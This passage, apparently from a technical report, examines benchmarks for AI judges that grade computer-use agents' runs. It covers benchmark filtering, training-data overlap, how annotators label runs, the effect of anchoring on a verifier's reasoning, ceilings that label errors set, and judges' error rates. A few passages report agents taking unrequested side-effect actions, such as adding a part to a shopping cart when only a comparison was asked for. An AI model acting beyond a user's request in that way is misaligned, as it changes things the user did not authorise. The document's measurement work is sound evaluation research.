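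### Run length and difficulty

*CUARewardBench* includes only runs of fewer than 25 steps, to limit annotation costs. *OSReward* has runs of up to 100 steps, although its web agents normally had to stop after 15 actions, or 30 on harder tasks. CUAStepBench runs average about 20 steps.

Limiting the length of trajectories probably raises judges' scores. When Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight judges on OSWorld runs in July 2026, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% beyond 16 steps, and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They measured the judges against OSWorld's checkers, so some of the apparent errors may be the checkers' own. A judge could also gain some accuracy on *OSReward* just by marking long runs as failures more often, because failed runs there are markedly longer than successful ones.

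*CUARewardBench* also filters tasks by difficulty. It drops tasks that none of its agents solved and tasks that at least eight of its ten agent configurations solved. The first rule alone removes 27.7% of the tasks.

The filter keeps only tasks with both successes and failures among the available runs, which prevents a judge from working out the verdict from the instruction alone. But it also removes unsolved tasks, where every run is a failure and every acceptance is an error. Someone training an agent on hard tasks will have many such runs, and the benchmark doesn't test judges on them.

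Before labelling, Sun and colleagues used an automatic check to remove runs that anti-bot systems had persistently blocked or that had crashed or frozen, so that any failure in the dataset would be the agent's fault. Of the 1,128 runs left, reviewers dropped 109 that still had quality problems instead of forcing a verdict on them. If Claude Opus 4.8 were right on only half of those 109, its accuracy would be about 86% instead of 89.7%. A reward model has to judge such runs unless the training system has a similar filter.

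The OSReward-Hard subset pushes scores in the other direction, because most of its runs are ones on which the annotators disagreed.

### CUAStepBench and its uncertainty filter

Wan and colleagues wanted hard cases, so they ran SeekJudge over a pool of candidate runs. SeekJudge separately scores its confidence that a run succeeded and its confidence that the run failed, and they kept the runs for which both scores were low. For this step they used the large "teacher" models whose outputs had trained SeekJudge-9B, the small version they evaluate. They then balanced the set by length, application and task type, and removed runs that repeated an error already covered.

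The filter removes runs on which SeekJudge was confident, whether it was right or wrong. If its confident verdicts are mostly right, this lowers its score. For example, a judge that is confident on 80% of runs, and right on 90% of those but only 60% of the rest, would have an accuracy of 84% on the whole pool and 60% after filtering. The filter would not lower the score of a judge whose errors were unrelated to SeekJudge's uncertainty.

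So the filter probably favours judges that work differently from SeekJudge. Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 on the benchmark, 77.9%. The labelling process may also have raised its score slightly, because it flagged suspicious labels for review and the team discarded seven runs that remained in dispute.

Wan and colleagues offer AgentRewardBench as a check because they did not select its runs. On that benchmark, SeekJudge-9B scores 14.0 F1 points higher than CUAJudge, an earlier judge running on GPT-5-mini. On CUAStepBench, its lead is 5.7 points. A filter that works against SeekJudge could explain the smaller lead, but the two datasets also differ in platform and in the share of successful runs.

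The filter discards the runs on which the teacher version of SeekJudge was confidently wrong, and no comparison between judges would reveal this omission. These are the errors a developer would most want to know about before using SeekJudge as a reward model, but a CUAStepBench score is little help in estimating how common they are.

The choice of F1 helps SeekJudge more clearly than the filter hurts it. An independent expert judged all 278 runs, and the expert's published scores are consistent with 145 successes and 133 failures. On that split, a judge that marked every run a success would have an F1 of 68.6%, slightly above CUAJudge's 68.5%.

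CUAJudge has a lower F1 than SeekJudge-9B, but their balanced accuracies are similar, at about 71% and 70%. CUAJudge's precision and recall imply that it accepts 61% of successful runs and rejects 82% of failed ones, while SeekJudge-9B accepts 81% and rejects 60%. SeekJudge-9B's lead in F1 therefore comes from accepting more runs.

### Overlap with judges' training data

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train judges on it, deliberately or not. The traceable overlaps in these papers involve tasks, websites and tuning data, not copied labels.

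SE-WSM, one of the judges tested on *CUARewardBench*, is a reward model trained on 860 runs from 43 of OSWorld's Chrome tasks. The benchmark's 272 runs include 30 on OSWorld's Chrome tasks, so SE-WSM's training data probably covered some of the same tasks. This overlap affects at most 11% of the benchmark. The overlap could be larger for other judges, because all 272 runs come from a collection that OSWorld's developers had already published. Anyone who trains a judge on that collection may include the test runs without noticing.

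Wan and colleagues report that SeekJudge-9B's training data shares no task goal with OSWorld or any benchmark they tested. The websites overlap, however, because the 594 web runs in the training data come from WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena, AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web, which together supplied most of the tasks in AgentRewardBench and some of those in CUAVerifierBench. SeekJudge-9B may therefore be more familiar with these sites than a judge trained on other data.

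It may also have an advantage on CUAStepBench, where the mix of platforms is close to that of its training data. Android accounts for 35% of the benchmark and 36% of the training runs. The two sets may come from similar collections, but the paper doesn't name the agents behind the benchmark runs, so readers can't check.

The overlap is more direct in the last step of SeekJudge, where a statistical model with few parameters turns seven scores into a verdict. Wan and colleagues fitted that model to labels from the same three benchmarks on which they report results. They disclose this and tested its effect by scoring each run with a version fitted only to other runs. The changes were small, with F1 going from 76.6% to 75.9% on AgentRewardBench, from 85.1% to 84.6% on OmniGUIRewardBench, and from 74.2% to 75.8% on CUAStepBench.

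Sun and colleagues trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, on about 100,000 examples. They compared every training instruction with every *OSReward* instruction using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and found no pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Reworded copies are therefore unlikely, but the two sets share most of their applications and several agent models, which makes *OSReward* an easier test for OS-Shepherd than for other judges. The team also tested OS-Shepherd on OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, which partly addresses this problem because the training data included no tasks or runs from those benchmarks.

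Prompts can also overfit a benchmark. Rosset and colleagues developed their verifier on the 140 in-house runs, so its results there are partly results on its own development data. In the experiments where an AI agent rewrote the prompts from scratch, a second agent checked that the first didn't copy test examples into them. The 106 contracted runs are a fairer test, although they come from the same agent. With GPT-5.2, the verifier's false positive rate was 1% on the 140 runs and 8% on the 106. Overfitting may have contributed to the gap, but so could the different tasks and annotators, and because so few runs failed, much of the gap could be due to chance.

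Lù and colleagues reduced this risk by reserving 51 tasks for development and 300 for testing. Their split can't prevent developers from training later judges on the test runs, which have been public since April 2025.

Outsiders usually can't check the training data of commercial models, but release dates help show whether a model could have trained on a benchmark's labels. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May, before *OSReward* was public, so their July scores are unlikely to reflect training on its labels. Models released after *OSReward* may have trained on them.

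## Getting expert labels and checking them

A judge's error rates are meaningful only if the expert labels are right. The experts have to read long records full of small details, and they sometimes miss one or disagree about what the user wanted.

### How annotators label a run

Six web-agent researchers who knew the tasks and the websites labelled the runs in AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.). For each run, an annotator read the goal, went through the screenshots, actions and reasoning in a purpose-built viewer, and answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it went round in loops. If the screenshots were not enough, the annotator could consult the page's accessibility tree or open the website. The annotators discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed on an answer.

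Most of the 1,302 success labels seem to reflect one person's judgement. A second annotator labelled only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, and the two agreed about success on 89.3% of them. If there were about 100 of these runs, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is roughly 82% to 94%. The check covered one agent on one of five task sets, so it doesn't measure agreement on the office or image-based tasks, where people may agree more or less often.

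Three annotators from a team of six computer-science graduate students labelled each *OSReward* run. Before labelling, Sun and colleagues had the students use the applications themselves to learn what each could do. The annotators worked independently in a viewer that replays a run step by step, and wrote down a reason for each verdict. A unanimous verdict became the label. When the annotators disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided.

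The three annotators were unanimous on 75% of the 1,128 runs, and the other 282 went to the senior reviewers. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed 83.3% of the time, because one of the three pairs still agrees in a two-to-one split. The paper also reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa, for several annotators) of 0.797. With two possible labels and 83.3% pairwise agreement, the ordinary alpha can't exceed about 0.67, so the published figure is not comparable with kappas from other papers.

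Sun and colleagues then re-examined 373 runs as candidates for OSReward-Hard, found that 18 (4.8%) had the wrong label, and corrected them. The other 646 runs did not get this extra review, but they were probably easier to label, since annotators had disagreed about most of the candidates.

CUAStepBench used fewer people and also had a model check the labels. Wan and colleagues had the same annotator check every label twice. Codex with GPT-5.5 then flagged 51 labels as suspicious. Two annotators reviewed these, corrected 12, and discarded the 7 runs they could not settle. The 12 corrected labels make up 4.3% of the final benchmark, and the corrections are probably right. But the audit could only find errors where Codex disagreed with the annotator. Any mistake they both made stayed in the benchmark and counts as a correct answer when Codex is scored as a judge.

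CUAVerifierBench has two sets of labels. In-house experts labelled 140 runs for outcome and process, following guidelines Rosset and colleagues wrote. For the other 106 runs, the team hired outside annotators through a company called Browserbase and tested how their labels changed when they saw a judge's reasoning.

### Labels before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning

The outside annotators first practised on 10 runs with known labels. Two of them then judged each of the 106 runs in two stages. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and a list of criteria without scores, and judged the outcome and process. In the informed stage, they saw the verdict and scores from Rosset and colleagues' verifier and said whether they agreed. The verifier had generated the criteria, so even the blind stage was not fully independent of it.

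After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, or 16.6%. They changed 31 from success to failure and 2 from failure to success, all in agreement with the verifier. Only one change went against it. The published error rates imply that the share of runs counted as successes fell from about 28% after the blind stage to about 16% after the informed stage.

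The changes could be corrections, or the annotators could have deferred to a confident and detailed verdict, an effect called anchoring. One annotator's comments support correction, because they describe agent errors that anyone can check against the record. In one run, the agent found a list of maps on the right page but never gave it to the user. In another, it chose a used Porsche as the cheapest match while a cheaper one was visible in the results. In a third, it listed services at UPS locations, but no screenshot showed those services. The annotator had accepted them because they sounded normal for UPS.

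The annotators also didn't always adopt the verifier's verdict. It differed from their blind labels on about 22 of the 106 runs, and from their labels after the informed stage on about 10. The study can't measure how much anchoring there was, which would require showing some annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasons, or asking some to look again without any verdict. Most of the changes were probably real corrections, but the process can't correct errors that both the annotators and the verifier miss.

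This matters because the main results for the 106 runs use the informed labels. Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier with GPT-5.2 in April 2026 and report a kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs of the verifier. In the comparison of the two stages, its kappa was 0.63 on the informed labels and 0.39 on the blind ones. It rejected 62% of the runs that annotators labelled successful before they saw its reasoning, and 35% of those they labelled successful afterwards.

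The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other depends on using the informed labels. The annotators' kappa with each other on outcomes was 0.57 in the blind stage and 0.53 in the informed stage. The verifier's kappa was 0.58 on the informed labels but only 0.39 on the blind ones. The comparison also favours the verifier because its kappa measures agreement with a label that combines several people's judgements, which should contain fewer individual mistakes than one annotator's verdict.

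The informed labels may also make rival judges look worse. WebJudge with o4-mini had a false positive rate of 40% on them. If it had accepted every run whose label changed from success to failure, its rate on the blind labels would be about 30%. The verifier's rate on the blind labels was 5%, so the choice between blind and informed labels can't explain the whole gap. The verifier also did better than WebJudge on the 140 in-house runs, for which the paper describes no informed stage, with a kappa of 0.64 against 0.44.

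The annotators' agreement with each other rose from 79.6% to 82.5% between the stages, even though their kappa fell. Fewer runs were marked as successes, so two people would agree more often by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%.

Process labels were less reliable. In the blind stage, the annotators agreed on 72.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.45. When the team instead counted an annotator's score of 0.8 or more on the criteria as a success, kappa was only 0.36. The two annotators' scores differed by 0.21 on average, enough to fall on opposite sides of the threshold for many runs. Seeing the verifier's reasoning reduced disputed outcomes from 21 to 18 but did not reduce disputed process labels.

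### What counts as success

People can also disagree because they apply different rules. The expert who rejected 8 of 30 AgentRewardBench success labels was applying guidelines written by Rosset and colleagues. In one of these runs, the user asked for the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. The original annotator may have missed the difference or considered any screenshot close enough.

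This was one expert's opinion of a small sample, but it shows how much the guidelines can matter. A judge that applied this expert's standard perfectly would reject those 8 runs, and AgentRewardBench would count every rejection as an error.

The benchmarks clearly differ in how they treat side effects. Lù and colleagues record them separately, so an agent that buys the right product and several irrelevant ones can get both a success label and a side-effect flag. Rosset and colleagues mark such a run as a failure. In one of their examples, the user asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.

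Sun and colleagues take a third approach, scoring each successful run for how closely its actions followed the user's intent. Of the 440 successful runs, 59 got a reduced score for minor unwanted actions that the agent had undone by the end, such as temporarily adding an item to a cart. The team removed one other run because it had a lasting unwanted effect. If a stricter benchmark counted all 59 as failures, 13% of the success labels would change.

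Another difference is how literally to take the request. Rosset and colleagues look for the user's primary intent. They assume that someone who wants a restaurant table doesn't mind which booking site the agent uses, unless the instruction makes clear that the site matters. A literal annotator could fail an agent for using OpenTable when the user had named Resy.

Purchases raise a similar problem. For a task that asked the agent to find a face wash and buy it on Amazon, Rosset and colleagues' criteria required the agent to go up to the final step of the purchase but not beyond. Rosset and colleagues count stopping there as correct unless the user has given permission to complete the transaction. Under this rule, the agent that left cereal in the cart could have earned a success label if it had continued to the checkout and stopped before paying, but an annotator who expected a completed order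 would still have failed it.

Rosset and colleagues score runs blocked by a site outage or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) the same way as runs blocked by a login wall. An agent that clearly reports the problem gets full credit for process, but the outcome counts as a failure. If the agent finds a correct answer elsewhere, the outcome counts as a success. *OSReward* excludes runs with persistent blocks, so it mostly avoids these cases.

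The teams come closer to agreeing on correct answers that the agent never verified. Sun and colleagues fail these answers. Rosset and colleagues fail any claim without evidence in the record and any answer from an incomplete search. For example, an agent can't establish the top hockey team in a conference by checking only one of its two divisions. But they accept some inferences, such as reporting that online booking is unavailable after looking through a business's pages and finding no booking button.

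A judge can apply these rules only if it is given them. Sun and colleagues gave all their judges the same prompt, including the rule about unverified answers. Rosset and colleagues built their definitions into their own verifier but left the original prompts of WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge unchanged. Some of the verifier's lead may therefore come from having the annotators' definition of success. Giving every judge the annotators' guidelines would show how much of the lead this explains.

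### The ceiling that label errors set

Even when everyone uses the same definition, mistakes in the labels limit the score that a judge can reach. Suppose two annotators each mislabel a share *e* of the runs, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement *A* is:

*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

Solving for *e* gives:

*e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

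For the 89.3% agreement on AgentRewardBench, *e* is about 5.7%. If a judge is really right on a share *q* of runs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, its measured accuracy *m* will be:

*m* = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

A perfect judge would score 94.3%, and a judge with a true accuracy of 90% would score 85.5%. A true gap of 10 points between two judges would shrink to 8.9.

The same calculation gives these results for other labels. The last column assumes the benchmark uses one annotator's verdict as its label. The first two kappas are estimates from the published agreement and success rates.

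| Labels | Agreement | Kappa | Implied error per annotator | Measured accuracy of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o agent on WebArena | 89.3% | about 0.78 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| *OSReward*, first pass | 83.3% | about 0.66 | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| CUAVerifierBench, outcome, blind stage | 79.6% | 0.57 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| CUAVerifierBench, process, blind stage | 72.8% | 0.45 | 16.2% | 83.8% |

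Combining annotators' labels raises the score a perfect judge would get. If three *OSReward* annotators each made independent errors on 9.2% of runs, a majority vote would be wrong on only 2.4%, and a perfect judge would score 97.6%. Where the annotators disagreed, the senior reviewers' decisions should be more accurate than a vote. Random label errors are therefore unlikely to explain why the best judge in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 89.7%.

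Label errors lower some scores more than others. Only 27% of the AgentRewardBench runs are labelled as successes. With a 5.7% label error rate, a perfect judge would score about 94% on precision but only about 84% on success recall. Failures are so common that the few mislabelled as successes would make up about 16% of the success labels, and a perfect judge would reject them all.

The benchmark's most precise judge, which ran on GPT-4o in April 2025, had a measured precision of 69.8%. Correcting for independent label errors under the same assumptions would raise this to about 72%, so those errors explain little of the judge's shortfall from 100%.

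The calculation breaks down if people and judges make the same mistakes. Two annotators who both miss a detail will agree, so their agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are. A judge that misses the same detail gets credit for a wrong verdict. If *j* is the judge's true error rate, *e* the error rate of the labels and *b* the share of runs on which both are wrong, then:

measured accuracy = 1 − *j* − *e* + 2*b*

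If a judge has a 10% error rate and the labels have a 5.7% error rate, the judge's measured accuracy is 85.5% when the errors are independent. If the judge repeats every label error, its measured accuracy is 95.7%, higher than the 94.3% a perfect judge would get. In general, a judge's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy when it repeats more than half of the label errors.

Human annotators and AI judges probably share some errors, because failed runs that look successful mislead both. Rosset and colleagues quote a CUAVerifierBench annotator who admitted to giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct", which is also a common fault in judges. Sun and colleagues report that both annotators and judges often misjudge the runs in OSReward-Hard. Blind labels may therefore make a lenient judge look more accurate than it is, and labels revised with a verifier's help may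 do the same for that verifier.

Wan and colleagues compare a person with a judge more directly. An independent expert worked from the same instructions, screenshots and actions as the judges, without seeing the CUAStepBench labels. The expert reached an accuracy of 80.9% and an F1 of 82.2%. Codex with GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 77.9%, and its precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 79%. With 278 runs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

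The expert scored 82.2% after a single reading of runs that Wan and colleagues had selected for being unclear. The final labels went through repeated checks, and if those checks got the labels right, a careful judge could score well above the expert. Codex was stricter than the expert. It accepted 70% of the successes and rejected about 89% of the failures, while the expert accepted 84% and rejected about 77%.

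### How reliable the checkers' labels are

Rule-based checkers are a cheaper source of labels, and their reliability can be tested in the same way. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that checkers had marked as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld.

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model first labelled every run using its full record. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The human reviews determined the labels for those 104 runs, with a majority vote where the two groups disagreed. For the remaining 46, the team used the verdict that both models had given.

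The audit found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had succeeded but the checker missed it. One WebArena agent, for example, correctly listed five book recommendations but failed the check. The other 7 (4.7%) came from broken tasks, such as a request for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. Another 5 runs had too little evidence to judge.

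Only the 16 missed successes are clearly wrong labels for testing a judge. In the 7 broken tasks, the checker may have been unfair to the agent, but the user still did not get the requested result, so "failure" is the correct outcome label for those runs under Rosset and colleagues' definition.

A perfect judge would accept the 16 successes that the checkers missed, so its false positive rate would be about 11% on a benchmark that used the checkers' verdicts as labels. When a judge is measured against checkers, some of its apparent leniency may therefore come from checkers that are too strict. Claude Opus 4.8's false positive rate on *OSReward* was also 11.1%, but against human labels.

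The rate of missed successes varied with the type of task. Dong and colleagues found 5 among 23 WebArena runs, 3 among 23 from VisualWebArena and 8 among 57 from OSWorld. They found none among the 24 from WorkArena, where the checkers look up specific records and fields in ServiceNow. These samples are small, and 0 out of 24 is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. But a program would plausibly be better at checking a database field than at recognising every acceptable written answer.

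The audit's own labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed 85.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. That probably understates their agreement on ordinary runs, since the set includes every run on which the models disagreed. On the same 104 runs, the share of checker verdicts marked wrong ranged from 7.7% when Claude Sonnet was the auditor to 20.2% when one of the human groups was. It was 13.5% for both the other human group and GPT-5.5. The choice of auditor can therefore change the result about as much as sampling error can.

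Screenshots also helped the models find checker errors. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 found 8 missed successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit that relies only on the agent's text and actions could overlook many checker errors.

Every run in this audit had a failure verdict, so the audit can't show how often checkers pass runs that failed. Wan and colleagues' blind review of OmniGUIRewardBench covered both kinds of verdict, but only where Codex and the checkers disagreed. The reviewer sided with Codex on 48 of 71 disputed runs (68%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 77%), so the checkers seem to have been wrong more often than Codex on these runs. But the checkers were right on the other 23, so replacing their labels with Codex's verdicts would have introduced new errors.

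A checker's mistakes can also be harder to average out than a person's, because it applies the same faulty rule to every run of its task and may reject the same valid solution from several agents. A human annotator may make an isolated slip that a second reader will catch. However, a checker avoids the errors people may make when they tire on a long run.

Reviewing the runs on which Codex and the checkers disagree can find many errors without labelling everything again. Wan and colleagues needed only 71 human reviews for about 1,000 runs. If the errors of Codex and the checkers were independent, both would be wrong on only about one run. If both tend to accept the same false successes, there could be many more such runs, and reviewing disagreements would find none of them. Reviewing a random sample of the runs on which they agree would help, but the sample would have to be fairly large. Even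 if a reviewer found no errors in 100 of these runs, the error rate among all the runs on which they agree could still be almost 4%.

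## Error rates on web tasks

The error rates for judges of web agents come mainly from two datasets, AgentRewardBench (April 2025) and CUAVerifierBench (April 2026). Their rates differ widely because the judges, the agents and the definitions of success all changed between them.

### AgentRewardBench in April 2025

Lù and colleagues scored 12 judges on the 1,106 test runs, 295 (26.7%) of which the experts had labelled as successes. Nine of the judges call a model once, giving it the agent's actions and reasoning plus either the final page's accessibility tree or the final screenshot. Two are versions of Pan and colleagues' judge rebuilt on GPT-4o, one using the final screenshot and the other a written caption of it. The last judge comes from NNetNav, a project that generates training data for web agents. It summarises how the page changed at each step, rates the run from 1 to 5 and counts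 it as a success at 4 or above.

| Judge | Precision | Success recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 74.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 14% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, caption (GPT-4o) | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 12% |
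| Pan and colleagues' judge, screenshot (GPT-4o) | 67.6% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 73.7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini, tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% | 20% |
| NNetNav (Llama 3.3 70B) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% | 27% |
| Rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% | 4% |

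The last column follows from the published precision and recall and the number of successes.

GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision of any judge. Of the 351 runs it accepted, 245 were successes and 106 were failures. The 95% interval for its precision is about 65% to 74%, and six other judges scored within 2.2 points of GPT-4o, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance. Ranking by balanced accuracy instead would put Qwen2.5-VL with the tree first, at 85.9% against 85.0% for GPT-4o.

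The checkers made 162 mistakes, slightly more than the GPT-4o judge's 156. They rejected 130 successful runs and accepted 32 failed ones, while the judge rejected 50 successful runs and accepted 106 failed ones.

Many of the failed runs were probably easy to reject. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 runs in the full dataset that went over the step budget, and 94% of those failed. An agent that runs out of steps usually hasn't claimed to be finished, so a judge has little reason to accept its run. The agent ended the run itself in only 283 of the 946 failures. If the test runs have the same mix and the GPT-4o judge's wrongful acceptances were all runs that the agent ended itself, the judge's false positive rate on such runs would be about 44% instead of 13%. The true rate is between the two, and it matters for newer agents that usually finish with a confident answer.

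### Differences between the task sets

The judges did much better on some task sets than on others. In this table, "GPT-4o" is the judge with the accessibility tree.

| Task set | Runs | Successes | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o success recall | GPT-4o false positive rate | Most precise judge | Checkers' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 77.8% | 87.5% | 2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree (87.5%) | 25.0% |
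| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 63.0% | 86.1% | 20% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot (64.8%) | 85.2% |
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 70.2% | 89.1% | 24% | GPT-4o, tree (70.2%) | 79.0% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 7% | Pan and colleagues' judge, caption (100%) | 100% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 63.0% | 55.8% | 6% | Three judges tied (66.7%) | 83.3% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that no judge is consistently best, and that developers should choose one to suit their tasks. The table supports the first point, but some of its columns cover too few runs to guide the choice. On AssistantBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right about 7 of the 8 runs it accepted and GPT-4o about 7 of 9, so the ten-point gap in precision comes from a single run. The checkers' 25% precision on the same tasks comes from one correct acceptance out of four. On WorkArena, the judge with perfect precision accepted only 30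 runs.

The difference is more reliable on the larger sets, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. GPT-4o accepts 20% of the failures on VisualWebArena and 6% on WorkArena++, and it misses 14% and 44% of the successes, respectively. It is therefore more lenient on VisualWebArena's shopping and forum tasks, which depend on images, than on WorkArena++'s long tasks in office software. Its precision is still 63.0% on both because successes are about twice as common on VisualWebArena.

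This judge's overall false positive rate of 13% is an average of quite different rates. Anyone using it on WebArena-style tasks should expect about 24%.

### Effects on agents' scores

The errors change the success rates that a benchmark would publish, and they don't affect every agent equally.

| Agent | All tasks: experts | All tasks: GPT-4o judge | All tasks: checkers | WebArena: experts | WebArena: GPT-4o judge | WebArena: checkers |
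|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (no VisualWebArena) | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's overall success rate, but it was strict on WorkArena++ and understated the GPT-4o and Llama agents' rates there. The checkers understated every agent's overall rate, by between 3 points (Qwen2.5-VL) and 15 points (GPT-4o).

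These uneven errors can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, the checkers put Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, at 29.5% against 25.6%, although the experts rated GPT-4o higher. The checkers also reversed the experts' order on WorkArena++, and they tied the two agents on VisualWebArena, where the experts put GPT-4o 14 points ahead. The judge also reversed the order on WebArena, but its ranking over all tasks matched the experts'.

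One cause is that some checkers require an exact answer. In an example from Lù and colleagues, the user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, but the checker accepts only the name and rejects the reply. An agent that tends to answer in sentences would lose more points this way than one that gives short answers. This may explain why the checkers lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on WebArena by 24 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only 4.

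### Side effects and loops

The same judges were far worse at detecting side effects. The experts flagged 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) for unnecessary actions that could have side effects. GPT-4o with the tree caught 66 of them, but it flagged roughly 860 runs in total, so its precision was 7.7%. A judge that flagged every run would have had a precision of 6.5%, and GPT-4o mini's was barely higher, at 6.6% to 7.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most precise, at 14%, but it missed more than half of the runs the experts flagged.

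The wording of the question may partly explain why GPT-4o flagged so many runs. It asks about unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects", and a literal reader might say yes to almost any detour. The experts seem to have needed much stronger grounds to say yes. A developer who used GPT-4o's flags to clean a training set would throw away most of the runs to remove a few bad ones.

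Judges can detect other problems, such as repetitive loops, which GPT-4o flagged with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall. Loops were much more common, occurring in about 53% of the runs, which makes high precision easier to reach.

### WebJudge's agreement with people

*An Illusion of Progress?* tested WebJudge, the main new judge of spring 2025, on six agents' attempts at the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web. At least two annotators labelled each run, and a third settled any disagreement. WebJudge matched the human labels on an average of 85.7% of runs with o4-mini and 83.6% with GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues' judge reached 79.5% with o4-mini.

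A variant called WebJudge-7B did slightly better, at 87.0%. It uses a small model to pick the relevant screenshots and o4-mini to give the verdict. The small model was trained on runs by three of the six agents, but the variant also beat the ordinary version on the other three, by 86.0% to 84.1%.

The published success rates also show which kind of error WebJudge tends to make. The disagreement rate is the sum of wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, and the gap between the judge's success rate and the annotators' is the difference between them. Solving for both and pooling the six agents gives these rates:

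| WebJudge model | Agreement | False positive rate | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 85.7% | about 9% | about 23% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | about 20% | about 11% |

The two versions agree with the expert labels at similar rates, but the o4-mini version is strict and the GPT-4o version is lenient. For filtering training data, the o4-mini version would be better by a wider margin than the difference in agreement.

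Agreement was lower for the two strongest agents. With o4-mini, it was 82.3% for Claude Computer Use 3.7 and 83.7% for OpenAI's Operator, against 85% to 89% for the others. This difference was mostly due to the base rate, since the weaker agents succeeded on only about 30% of tasks. Kappa was about 0.65 for the two strongest agents and between 0.65 and 0.74 for the rest.

WebJudge also benefited from detailed rules about search filters in its Online-Mind2Web prompt. For example, a run fails if the user asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25. Such rules suit a benchmark with many filtering tasks but may be less useful elsewhere.

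### CUAVerifierBench in April 2026

Rosset and colleagues compared WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge with their own Universal Verifier, which checks a run's screenshots against criteria written for its task. They tested the older judges with their usual models and again with GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier also uses. All the runs come from Fara-7B.

| Judge | Model | In-house runs (140): false positive rate | In-house: missed successes | Contracted runs (106): false positive rate | Contracted: missed successes |
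|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the lowest false positive rate on both sets, but it marks nearly a third of the successful runs in each as failures. The results on the 106 contracted runs deserve more weight because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on the in-house runs. The contracted runs include about 89 failures, so the 95% interval for the verifier's 8% false positive rate on them is roughly 4% to 15%.

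Even a false positive rate of 8% leaves many failures among the accepted runs when the agent is weak. On the contracted runs, the verifier accepted about 12 successes and 7 failures, a precision of about 62%. On the in-house runs, where more than half succeeded, its precision was about 99%. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o had a precision of about 22% on the contracted runs.

The contracted labels probably favour the verifier, because the annotators settled on them after reading its reasoning. Rosset and colleagues don't report how the other judges performed against the blind labels, so the size of the verifier's lead on those labels is unknown.

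#### Model or design

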